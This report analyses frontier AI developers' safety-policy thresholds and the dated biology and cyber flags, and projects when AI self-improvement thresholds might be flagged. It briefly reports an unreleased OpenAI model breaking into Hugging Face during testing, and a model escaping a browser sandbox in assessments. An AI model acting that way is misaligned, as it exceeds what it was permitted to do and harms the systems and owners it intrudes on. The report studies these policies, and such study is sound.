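# What the gap between biological and cyber warnings in frontier AI says about when autonomy and AI research thresholds follow

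## What are the thresholds, and what does it mean to flag one?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety policies that define, in advance, the levels of capability they consider dangerous. These levels are called capability thresholds. Each describes something a model could do, or help a person do, that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as coaching a novice through making a known pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. When a model reaches a threshold, the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such policies, but they set rather different thresholds.

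Since 2025, developers have announced that models have reached, or might have reached, some of these thresholds. In this report, a flag is a public statement of either kind, and a gap is the calendar time between one developer's flags for two domains. OpenAI flagged biology about seven months before cyber. Autonomy thresholds cover models that could operate or copy themselves for long periods without human help, and AI research thresholds cover AI that replaces researchers or greatly speeds up their work. Whether the gap between biology and cyber helps predict when developers will flag these two domains depends first on what the thresholds require and what a flag means.

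### Why the lines come first, and how a flag comes about

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its thresholds for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it passes five tests. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible path from it to the harm. The harm must be severe, new in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last test is much of the reason for setting thresholds in advance, because a developer cannot wait for the first accident and then adjust. Safeguards also take time to build, so OpenAI commits to starting on them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

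OpenAI's formal decision begins with automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software tools they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff then compile a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, who can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study such as expert red-teaming (hired attempts to draw out the dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory trial. Test scores alone do not settle the decision, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. Senior management accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the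 process.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues critique it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. These reports appear every three to six months and describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

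Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends more on judgement as useful tests run out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in its policy. It added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The date of a flag is the date a model acquired a capability plus a delay for testing, deliberation and publication. The final part of that delay can be very short. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. The delay can also run to months. The gap between two flags therefore reflects the difference between the two delays as well as the time between the two capabilities. If a developer took two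 months to flag the first domain and almost no time to flag the second, flags seven months apart would mean the capabilities arrived about nine months apart.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI uses two levels. High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. Critical means that a model introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The five thresholds that matter for the gap and for what follows it are paraphrased below.

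| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cyber, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
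| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| AI self-improvement, High | Have an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline | High-standard security |
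| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

In practice, biology represents the whole first category, because OpenAI puts biological tests first and also uses them as the indicator for chemistry.

"High" refers to a different level of capability in each of the three rows where it appears. In biology, it concerns how much a model's advice helps a novice, so a model that only answers questions could qualify. In cyber, it concerns work that the model carries out by itself. In self-improvement, it concerns the model's effect on one company's staff, which evaluators cannot establish by examining the model alone because it depends on how researchers use it. OpenAI chose each level by the harm it could lead to and did not try to space the levels evenly on a scale of general ability,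 so the definitions give no reason to expect equal intervals between them.

Either of two indicators would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The leading indicator is an agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks, or five months, per generation.

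Dividing the present rate of progress by an earlier baseline rate yields an acceleration factor. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a factor of 5.

### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's current policy lists four thresholds, and none of them is for cyber. OpenAI's gap between biology and cyber has no counterpart there, so a comparison of the two companies has to run through biology and AI research. (One of Anthropic's four, on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, has more to do with autonomy.)

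Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold.

The upper threshold is for novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model meets the threshold if it can take such a team from design through to dissemination by replacing an expert they would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

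The threshold for automated research and development covers any field in which fast progress could upset international security, energy and robotics among them. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research itself. There are two ways to meet it:

1. **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could fully replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
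2. **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

The second route involves a doubled rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as AI making two baseline years of progress in one year. It illustrates this with effective scale-up, which combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows threefold in a baseline year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 for one year and 9 × 9 = 81 for two. A doubled rate therefore means a scale-up of 81 in one year, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because researchers are one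 input among several and progress may not rise in proportion to any one input.

To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as both of Anthropic's baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models.

In July 2026, Anthropic decided how to treat one case where the pair matters. Suppose progress runs at 10 points a year on some scale, as it always has, but would have fallen to 5 without AI tools. AI has doubled the pace relative to a world without it, but the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It argues that the forces slowing progress might keep cancelling AI's contribution, in which case the trend should continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch the start of a runaway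 process, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

Because this threshold uses the word "expects", a company can meet it on a forecast, before any model has shown the doubling. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's determination of 10 November 2026 rested on expectations of this kind. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold pace that has already been achieved and sustained for months. Both companies would describe theirs as a threshold for AI research, but Anthropic's is much easier to reach on this measure, so the two companies would not be reporting the same event if each flagged its own.

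### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Of the two research levels, one concerns AI substantially speeding up AI development compared with historical rates, and the other concerns a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. These resemble Anthropic's two routes, except that Google DeepMind does not quantify the acceleration.

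Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels for its early-warning evaluations. A model that reaches one is close enough that a later model, or the same model with better tools, might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The alert prompts further assessment and preparation. It is a third kind of announcement, weaker than a statement that a model has reached the critical level, so comparing Google DeepMind's dates with OpenAI's requires checking whether each Google DeepMind date refers to an alert or a critical level.

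### Which wording is in force

All three policies have changed since their first versions, and the AI research thresholds have changed most. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, the automation of entry-level research work and a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that as a claim about researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in April that it meant aggregate capabilities. Anthropic
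 added the ruling on a constant or slowing trend in July. The threshold has had five wordings in under two years, and Anthropic concedes in its changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy tied capability levels to required mitigations, backed by a commitment to pause development. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a model past the AI research threshold and cannot yet make a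 strong case that it has contained the risk. On balance, declaring that a model has crossed a threshold now has milder consequences for the company than it would have under the old rules, which may make the company more willing to do so.

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, is the latest wording. It was evidently still current in mid-November, when Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than August. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report from early November, reports that Anthropic is considering an update to the policy meant to preserve human control over the development of its models.

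OpenAI's wording in the table above is older. It comes from version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework, which replaced the December 2023 original on 15 April 2025. Version 2 broke up the Model Autonomy category, keeping self-improvement as a full threshold and moving the rest to a list of research topics. In a separate May 2026 document on Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

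On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The decision came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was also responding to the possibility that a model might reach Critical in cyber. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. As of December 2026, version 2 appears to still be in force until the new version replaces it.

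### Precautionary flags and findings

A developer raises a precautionary flag when it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and issues a finding when it believes the model has reached it. OpenAI did both for the model Astra within a month.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and now believed the model met the threshold. The definition of Critical was the same in both posts, and OpenAI's conclusion changed because it had more evidence.

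With the first announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation. A precautionary flag can burden a developer nearly as much as a finding that the model has reached the threshold, so OpenAI has some reason not to raise one lightly.

A precautionary flag is a less precise measurement, though. How early it comes depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. If the available tests are easy, models will get top scores while still some way short of the real capability, and the developer will have to concede that it can't rule out the threshold. With harder tests, the same developer could have waited another generation before flagging. A precautionary flag may also turn out to have been unnecessary, though Astra's did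 not. The gap between the date of a precautionary flag in one domain and the date of a finding in another therefore partly reflects the state of the tests.

OpenAI has also given notice before raising any flag. According to its August post, in June 2025 it set out the safeguards it was preparing because its models were approaching High in biology. That was a forecast and should be counted separately from both kinds of flag.

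### Time horizon, doubling time and capability index

Flags are few and irregular, so analyzing the time between them requires a continuous measure of progress. Three such measures recur in the argument.

A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is only about 32 minutes, so a time horizon must always be given with its success rate. The model may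 finish a two-hour task in five minutes, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can run unattended for two hours.

The **doubling time** is how long it takes the best time horizon among available models to double. If the horizon grows from H₀ to H₁ over t months, the doubling time is t ÷ log₂(H₁/H₀). For example, a horizon that grows from two hours to 16 in a year has doubled three times, so its doubling time is four months. At that pace, going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes another 3.3 doublings, or a little over 13 months. This projection assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that 160-hour tasks differ from 16-hour tasks only in length.

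A **capability index** combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark isn't enough because models soon approach full marks, and their scores no longer distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. The statistical method uses the scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 140, and the odds of success rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 10 points of ability. A model at 140 would then score 50%, a model at 150 about 73%, and a model at 130 about 27%. Benchmarks of overlapping difficulty make it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

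Points on such an index don't convert to hours or dollars, but points per year can still measure the rate of progress. If the best score used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 14, the acceleration factor is 1.75, which is below the doubling in Anthropic's policy. This calculation assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. Anthropic's example of 9 and 81 relies on a similar assumption, because doubling the rate there means doubling the growth in the logarithm of effective scale-up.

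## How long was the gap between the biological and cyber flags?

OpenAI flagged biology on 17 July 2025 and cyber on 5 February 2026, 203 days later. The two flags are comparable because both were precautionary and concerned OpenAI's High level. The records of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to use because Anthropic has no cyber threshold and Google DeepMind announced a cyber alert before a biological one. The table lists the announcements in order, including some that fall short of a flag. "Biology" again covers both chemical and biological weapons, and for Anthropic and Google DeepMind it also covers radiological and nuclear ones.

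| Date | Developer and model | Domain and level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Biology, Medium | Rating under the 2023 framework |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, o3-mini | Autonomy, Medium | Rating under the 2023 framework |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research | Cyber, Medium | Rating under the 2023 framework |
| 16 April to 9 May 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber, alert | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
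| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology, ASL-3 | Precautionary flag |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, upcoming models | Biology, High | Forecast |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Precautionary flag |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology, alert | Alert reached, critical level not ruled out until later |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, upcoming models | Cyber, High | Forecast |
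| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Precautionary flag |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber, no threshold | Restricted release, not a flag |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Precautionary flag |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Finding |

### Two precautionary flags at OpenAI

OpenAI issued its first High flag in biology for ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs commands on a computer and writes long research reports. The flag appears in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published on launch day, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* also notes it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5 in August.

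ChatGPT agent may not have been the first model to deserve the biological flag. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, it performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Transformer points to a test on which the agent did much better, with four of ten questions right against 1.5 for o3, but ten questions is a very small sample. If OpenAI had flagged o3 instead, in the system card it released in April 2025, the gap to the cyber flag would have been nine or ten months.

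For cyber, OpenAI had a more explicit rule. It studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one test for each:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeds.
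- CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. The model gets neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, and OpenAI scores single attempts, because this test is meant to measure consistency.
- Cyber Range, in which the model must carry out a whole operation in an emulated network.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the tests are easier than real attacks. Capture-the-flag challenges have pre-scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the emulated networks have no active defenders. OpenAI flagged the model because it could no longer rule out High capability.

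GPT-5.3-Codex improved little on the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in two of these tests. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cyber but below High. Either that small difference or an improvement on Cyber Range took GPT-5.3-Codex over the High threshold.

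Outside testing also suggests that the February flag came early relative to the capability. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Model Evaluation* reports strong performance on individual tasks but no completed scenarios on CyScenarioBench, the company's benchmark of longer operations. Irregular calls the High label a conservative deployment posture. OpenAI claimed in the system card only that it could not rule out that the model had reached High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and wrote on X that the model "hits" High, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

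OpenAI may have set a lower bar for flagging biology than for flagging cyber. In February 2026, all the models in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on a virology troubleshooting test. They all scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI ran that test without web browsing. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex and the GPT-5 series as High in biology. A precautionary policy can justify that, since a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people. But if OpenAI was more willing to flag biology than cyber on mixed test results, some of the 203-day gap reflects a difference in caution rather than the order in which the capabilities arrived.

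OpenAI also changed its cyber tests during the gap. It introduced Cyber Range in April 2025, removed trivial capture-the-flag tasks in July, and added Cyber Range scenarios in August, November and February. Harder tests delay a precautionary flag, so removing the easy tasks would lengthen the gap, though by an unknown amount.

### Counting from the first warning

OpenAI gave a warning in each domain before raising the flag there. In a June 2025 post, it said that models were approaching High in biology. In its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, it said it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". Going by the months alone, the warnings came 124 to 182 days apart, or roughly five months.

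OpenAI raised the biological flag between two and a half and six and a half weeks after the biological warning, and the cyber flag about ten to fourteen weeks after the cyber warning. Because the cyber delay was longer, the gap between the two warnings is shorter than the gap between the two flags.

Counting from the biology warning in June 2025 to the cyber flag in February 2026 gives a third answer, 220 to 249 days. This comparison is weak because it mixes a forecast about future models with a judgement on an existing one. The mistake is easy to make because news coverage can present either announcement as the moment OpenAI "warned" about a risk.

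The warning dates may be more useful for planning. A government preparing for the next threshold would rather hear that it is close than learn on launch day that a model may have reached it. The flags are better for measuring progress because they followed tests of particular models, whereas OpenAI can issue a warning whenever it chooses.

### From High to Critical in cyber

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold in cyber, 208 days after the High flag in that domain. The similar gap of 203 days was between the biological and cyber High flags, so the two intervals don't establish a seven-month pattern for moving from one level to the next.

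The two intervals also share a date, the February day when OpenAI raised its High flag in cyber. Any error in that date makes one interval longer and the other shorter by the same amount. If OpenAI had raised the flag 30 days earlier, the first interval would have been 173 days and the second 238, still 411 in total. Their near equality therefore depends heavily on when OpenAI made that one decision.

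The second interval shortens to 183 days if it is measured between two precautionary warnings. The High flag in February was precautionary, and so was OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, on 7 August.

The September finding has stronger evidence than either High flag. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, and run commands on the machine. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Both are much the kind of work that the Critical threshold describes, whereas the High flag relied on easier substitutes.

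OpenAI raised both High flags at launch, but it flagged Critical before releasing Astra. This makes little difference to the day count. Astra launched on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which makes the interval from launch to launch 210 days. But OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so the launch date reflects that work as well as the speed of technical progress.

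At the Critical level, the order of the domains may be reversed, with cyber first. In its September announcements, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cyber and mentioned no such designation in biology. A month earlier, its *GPT-5.6 August Update* still treated the company's released models as High in both domains.

### The older Medium level

OpenAI's original 2023 framework had a level below High, called Medium, that version 2 dropped. The Medium ratings provide a second sample of the gap from the same company. OpenAI rated o1-preview, its first reasoning model, Medium in biology in September 2024. It rated o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, Medium in autonomy in January 2025, and deep research, a system that searches the web and compiles reports, Medium in cyber in February 2025.

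Cyber followed biology by about five months, or between 124 and 180 days going by the months alone. Autonomy came between them, about a month before cyber. Biology also came before cyber at High, where the gap was somewhat longer.

The Medium ratings are weaker evidence than a pair of High flags. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium under the old framework, so the rating had milder consequences and OpenAI had less reason to hesitate before assigning it. Still, this is the only other case in which one developer's models reached the same risk level in both biology and cyber.

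### Anthropic has one date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards tied to capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the safeguards provisionally. Anthropic raised this precautionary flag 56 days before OpenAI raised its own in biology.

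There was no cyber counterpart. Anthropic wrote in the same card that its policy set no formal cyber threshold at any safety level, because it thought the domain needed ongoing assessment instead. The current policy has none either. Anthropic still recognizes the risk, even without committing to a threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that every member's framework, including Anthropic's, identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

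Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 for cyber capability, informally using the label ASL-3 for a model that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones scale up. The model solved 22 of 39 challenges on the public benchmark Cybench and two of four challenges that involved attacking several machines in a network. Anthropic concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were not catastrophically risky. So in May 2025 it thought the model might have reached a biological threshold but saw no comparable cyber danger, which is consistent with the order of the flags at OpenAI.

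The closest substitute for a later cyber date is April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Using that date gives a gap of 314 to 343 days, more than 1.5 times as long as OpenAI's. But a company can restrict a release without finding that a model has reached any defined level. No cyber threshold required Anthropic to act, and its decision could have depended on how ready its safeguards and partners were. The April date therefore doesn't establish when the model, or an earlier one, would have met a threshold like OpenAI's High.

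### Google DeepMind's order depends on what counts

Google DeepMind's alerts came in the opposite order, with cyber first. The company published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". By the 9 May version, it had added the results, which showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The biological alert followed on 1 August in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The gap was 84 to 107 days, depending on when the company first published the cyber result.

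The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reached the cyber alert dates from 25 March, but readers could not learn of the alert until three to six and a half weeks later.

An alert is weaker than OpenAI's flags, however, because Google DeepMind sets it "significantly below" the critical level. That safety margin need not be equally wide in each domain. If the cyber alert is set further below its critical level than the biological one, the cyber alert will tend to come first even when biology is closer to real danger.

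Some evidence supports that reading. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind went beyond the biological alert and said it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. For cyber, it said the model had not reached that level. Saying that a critical level cannot be ruled out is equivalent to OpenAI's precautionary flag. By that standard, Google DeepMind flagged biology on 1 August 2025 and had not flagged cyber.

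It still had not done so half a year later. According to a passage from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, the model was more capable in cyber than its predecessor but remained at the alert threshold, short of the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card to 19 February 2026. A gap measured between precautionary flags would therefore be longer than 202 days, with biology first.

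But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, states that further analysis showed Deep Think had not reached the critical level for biology. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biological alert either, even though it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory knowledge. In the meantime, the company had adopted version 3 of its framework, which its *Frontier Safety* page dates to 22 September 2025. This version shifted the focus from mainly what a model can do to how much additional harm it could be expected to cause. The cyber alert remained in force under the new rules.

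The same developer's record therefore supports three accounts: cyber came first by about three months, biology came first by more than six months, or there was a cyber alert and no biological one. The third has the advantage of applying one set of rules to both domains. Further comparisons will need the same care, because Google DeepMind (2025) added another tier, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains in April 2026.

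The cyber results also show that models can improve considerably without a change in official status. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think each solved four of 12 hard challenges on the company's main cyber benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same official status, solved 11 of the 12, but none of the 13 in a harder new version.

### The range, and how many observations are in it

The next table counts forward from biology to cyber. A negative number means that cyber came first.

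| What is compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, flag to flag | 203 days |
| OpenAI, High, warning to warning | 124 to 182 days |
| OpenAI, High, biology warning to cyber flag | 220 to 249 days |
| OpenAI, Medium, rating to rating | 124 to 180 days |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 to the Mythos Preview restriction | 314 to 343 days |
| Google DeepMind, alert to alert | −107 to −84 days |
| Google DeepMind, critical level not ruled out | More than 202 days, with the biological flag later withdrawn |

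The gap ranges from about three and a half months in one direction to about eleven months in the other. Within OpenAI, it is four to eight months, and the biological flag always comes first below the Critical level.

The seven rows contain only three completed pairs in which a developer used the same kind of announcement for both domains: OpenAI at High, OpenAI at Medium and Google DeepMind's alerts. The three rows for OpenAI's High level describe the same two developments from different starting points, the two for Google DeepMind also overlap, and Anthropic's row has a real flag at only one end. Biology came first in two of the three pairs and cyber in the other. Only the OpenAI pair at High consists of flags in the strict sense.

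Even these three are not fully independent. Two come from one company, and the developers share some of their biological tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use virology questions from the research group SecureBio and protocol questions from FutureHouse, another research organisation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all raised precautionary flags in biology between 22 May and 1 August 2025, a span of 71 days. Whatever the reason for this timing, the three flags are closer to one observation than to three. The models may have become capable at about the same time, the same tests may no longer have been able to rule out dangerous capability in any of them, or each company may have found it easier to flag biology once a competitor had done so.

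## What can one gap predict about the next?

The simplest projection is that the next domain follows after the same interval. OpenAI tracks three domains. It flagged cyber as High on 5 February 2026, 203 days after biology, which left only AI self-improvement without a High flag. Adding another 203 days gives 27 August 2026. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so projecting a date for its AI research threshold requires using OpenAI's interval twice. Adding 406 days to the date of its biological flag, 22 May 2025, gives 2 July 2026.

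Nobody appears to have published this projection, so both dates are reconstructions of what someone might infer from a seven-month gap. The closest published work is *AI and Biological Risk*, which estimates when AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons. Its estimate is late 2026, based partly on extrapolating METR's time horizon for software tasks, but it calls evaluations in other domains "at best very weak proxies" for biological capability. If so, the gap between biology and cyber is also weak evidence about AI research.

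Direct forecasts of the self-improvement flag placed it much later. In November 2025, 45 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) put High at 16 December 2028 and Critical at September 2031. In December, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a thinly traded Manifold market, gave a 31% chance of reaching High before the first half of 2027. Both forecasts predate the cyber flag, so neither could reflect the 203-day gap.

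The projection also depends on which announcements one measures between. Using OpenAI's warnings instead of its flags, June 2025 for biology and November 2025 for cyber, would put the next warning between early March and the end of May 2026. But OpenAI had already warned about biology in February 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a review of survey forecasts, quotes that month's system card for deep research, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Counting from that warning moves the projection about four months later, to between early July and late September 2026.

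### How much a single gap rules out

Suppose flags arrive at random at a constant average rate of r per day, and nobody knows r. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a gap lasts longer than y days is e^(−ry). A forecast for the next gap takes four steps:

1. Give each possible rate a starting weight of 1/r. This is a common way to express ignorance of scale, because one to ten flags a year get the same total weight as one to ten flags a decade.
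2. Work out how well each rate fits the observed gaps. The probability density of a gap of x days is r·e^(−rx). For n gaps that sum to S days, the densities multiply to r^n·e^(−rS).
3. Multiply the two. Each rate now has the weight r^(n−1)·e^(−rS).
4. Average e^(−ry), the chance of a gap longer than y, over all rates with these weights. The weights add up to (n−1)!/S^n. With the extra factor e^(−ry), the total is (n−1)!/(S+y)^n. Dividing the second total by the first gives **(S/(S+y))^n**.

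Given OpenAI's one gap of 203 days, the chance that the next gap is longer than y days is 203/(203+y). This equals 50% at 203 days, so the median forecast is 27 August 2026. The 90% range runs from about 11 days to about 10.6 years, or from 16 February 2026 to August 2036. The chance of a flag by the end of 2026 is 62%, twice what Manifold's traders gave two months before the cyber flag.

With a single gap, the strange starting weights have little effect on the enormous range. If two gaps come from the same exponential distribution, the chance that the second is more than k times as long as the first is 1/(1+k), whatever the rate. For k = 19 that is 5%, and 19 × 203 days is 10.6 years. By symmetry, there is a 5% chance that the second gap is less than a nineteenth of the first, which is 11 days.

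Anthropic's projection is even less precise because it depends on two future gaps. The chance that both last at most y days is (y/(203+y))², which gives a 90% range of about two months to 21 years.

The range describes only what follows from the gap by itself. There is plenty of other evidence about how fast AI is improving, so a reader can accept the range without expecting a wait of ten or twenty years.

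Under the exponential assumption, each day without a flag is evidence of a slow rate, so the forecast moves later as the wait goes on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement, 154 days after the cyber flag. By the formula, the chance of a flag by 27 August would have dropped from 50% to 12%, and the median forecast would have moved to 1 July 2027. Someone who believed in a regular seven-month rhythm would instead have expected the flag in seven weeks. A single gap can't show which of them is right, because it contains no information about how much gaps vary.

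### The doubtful second gap

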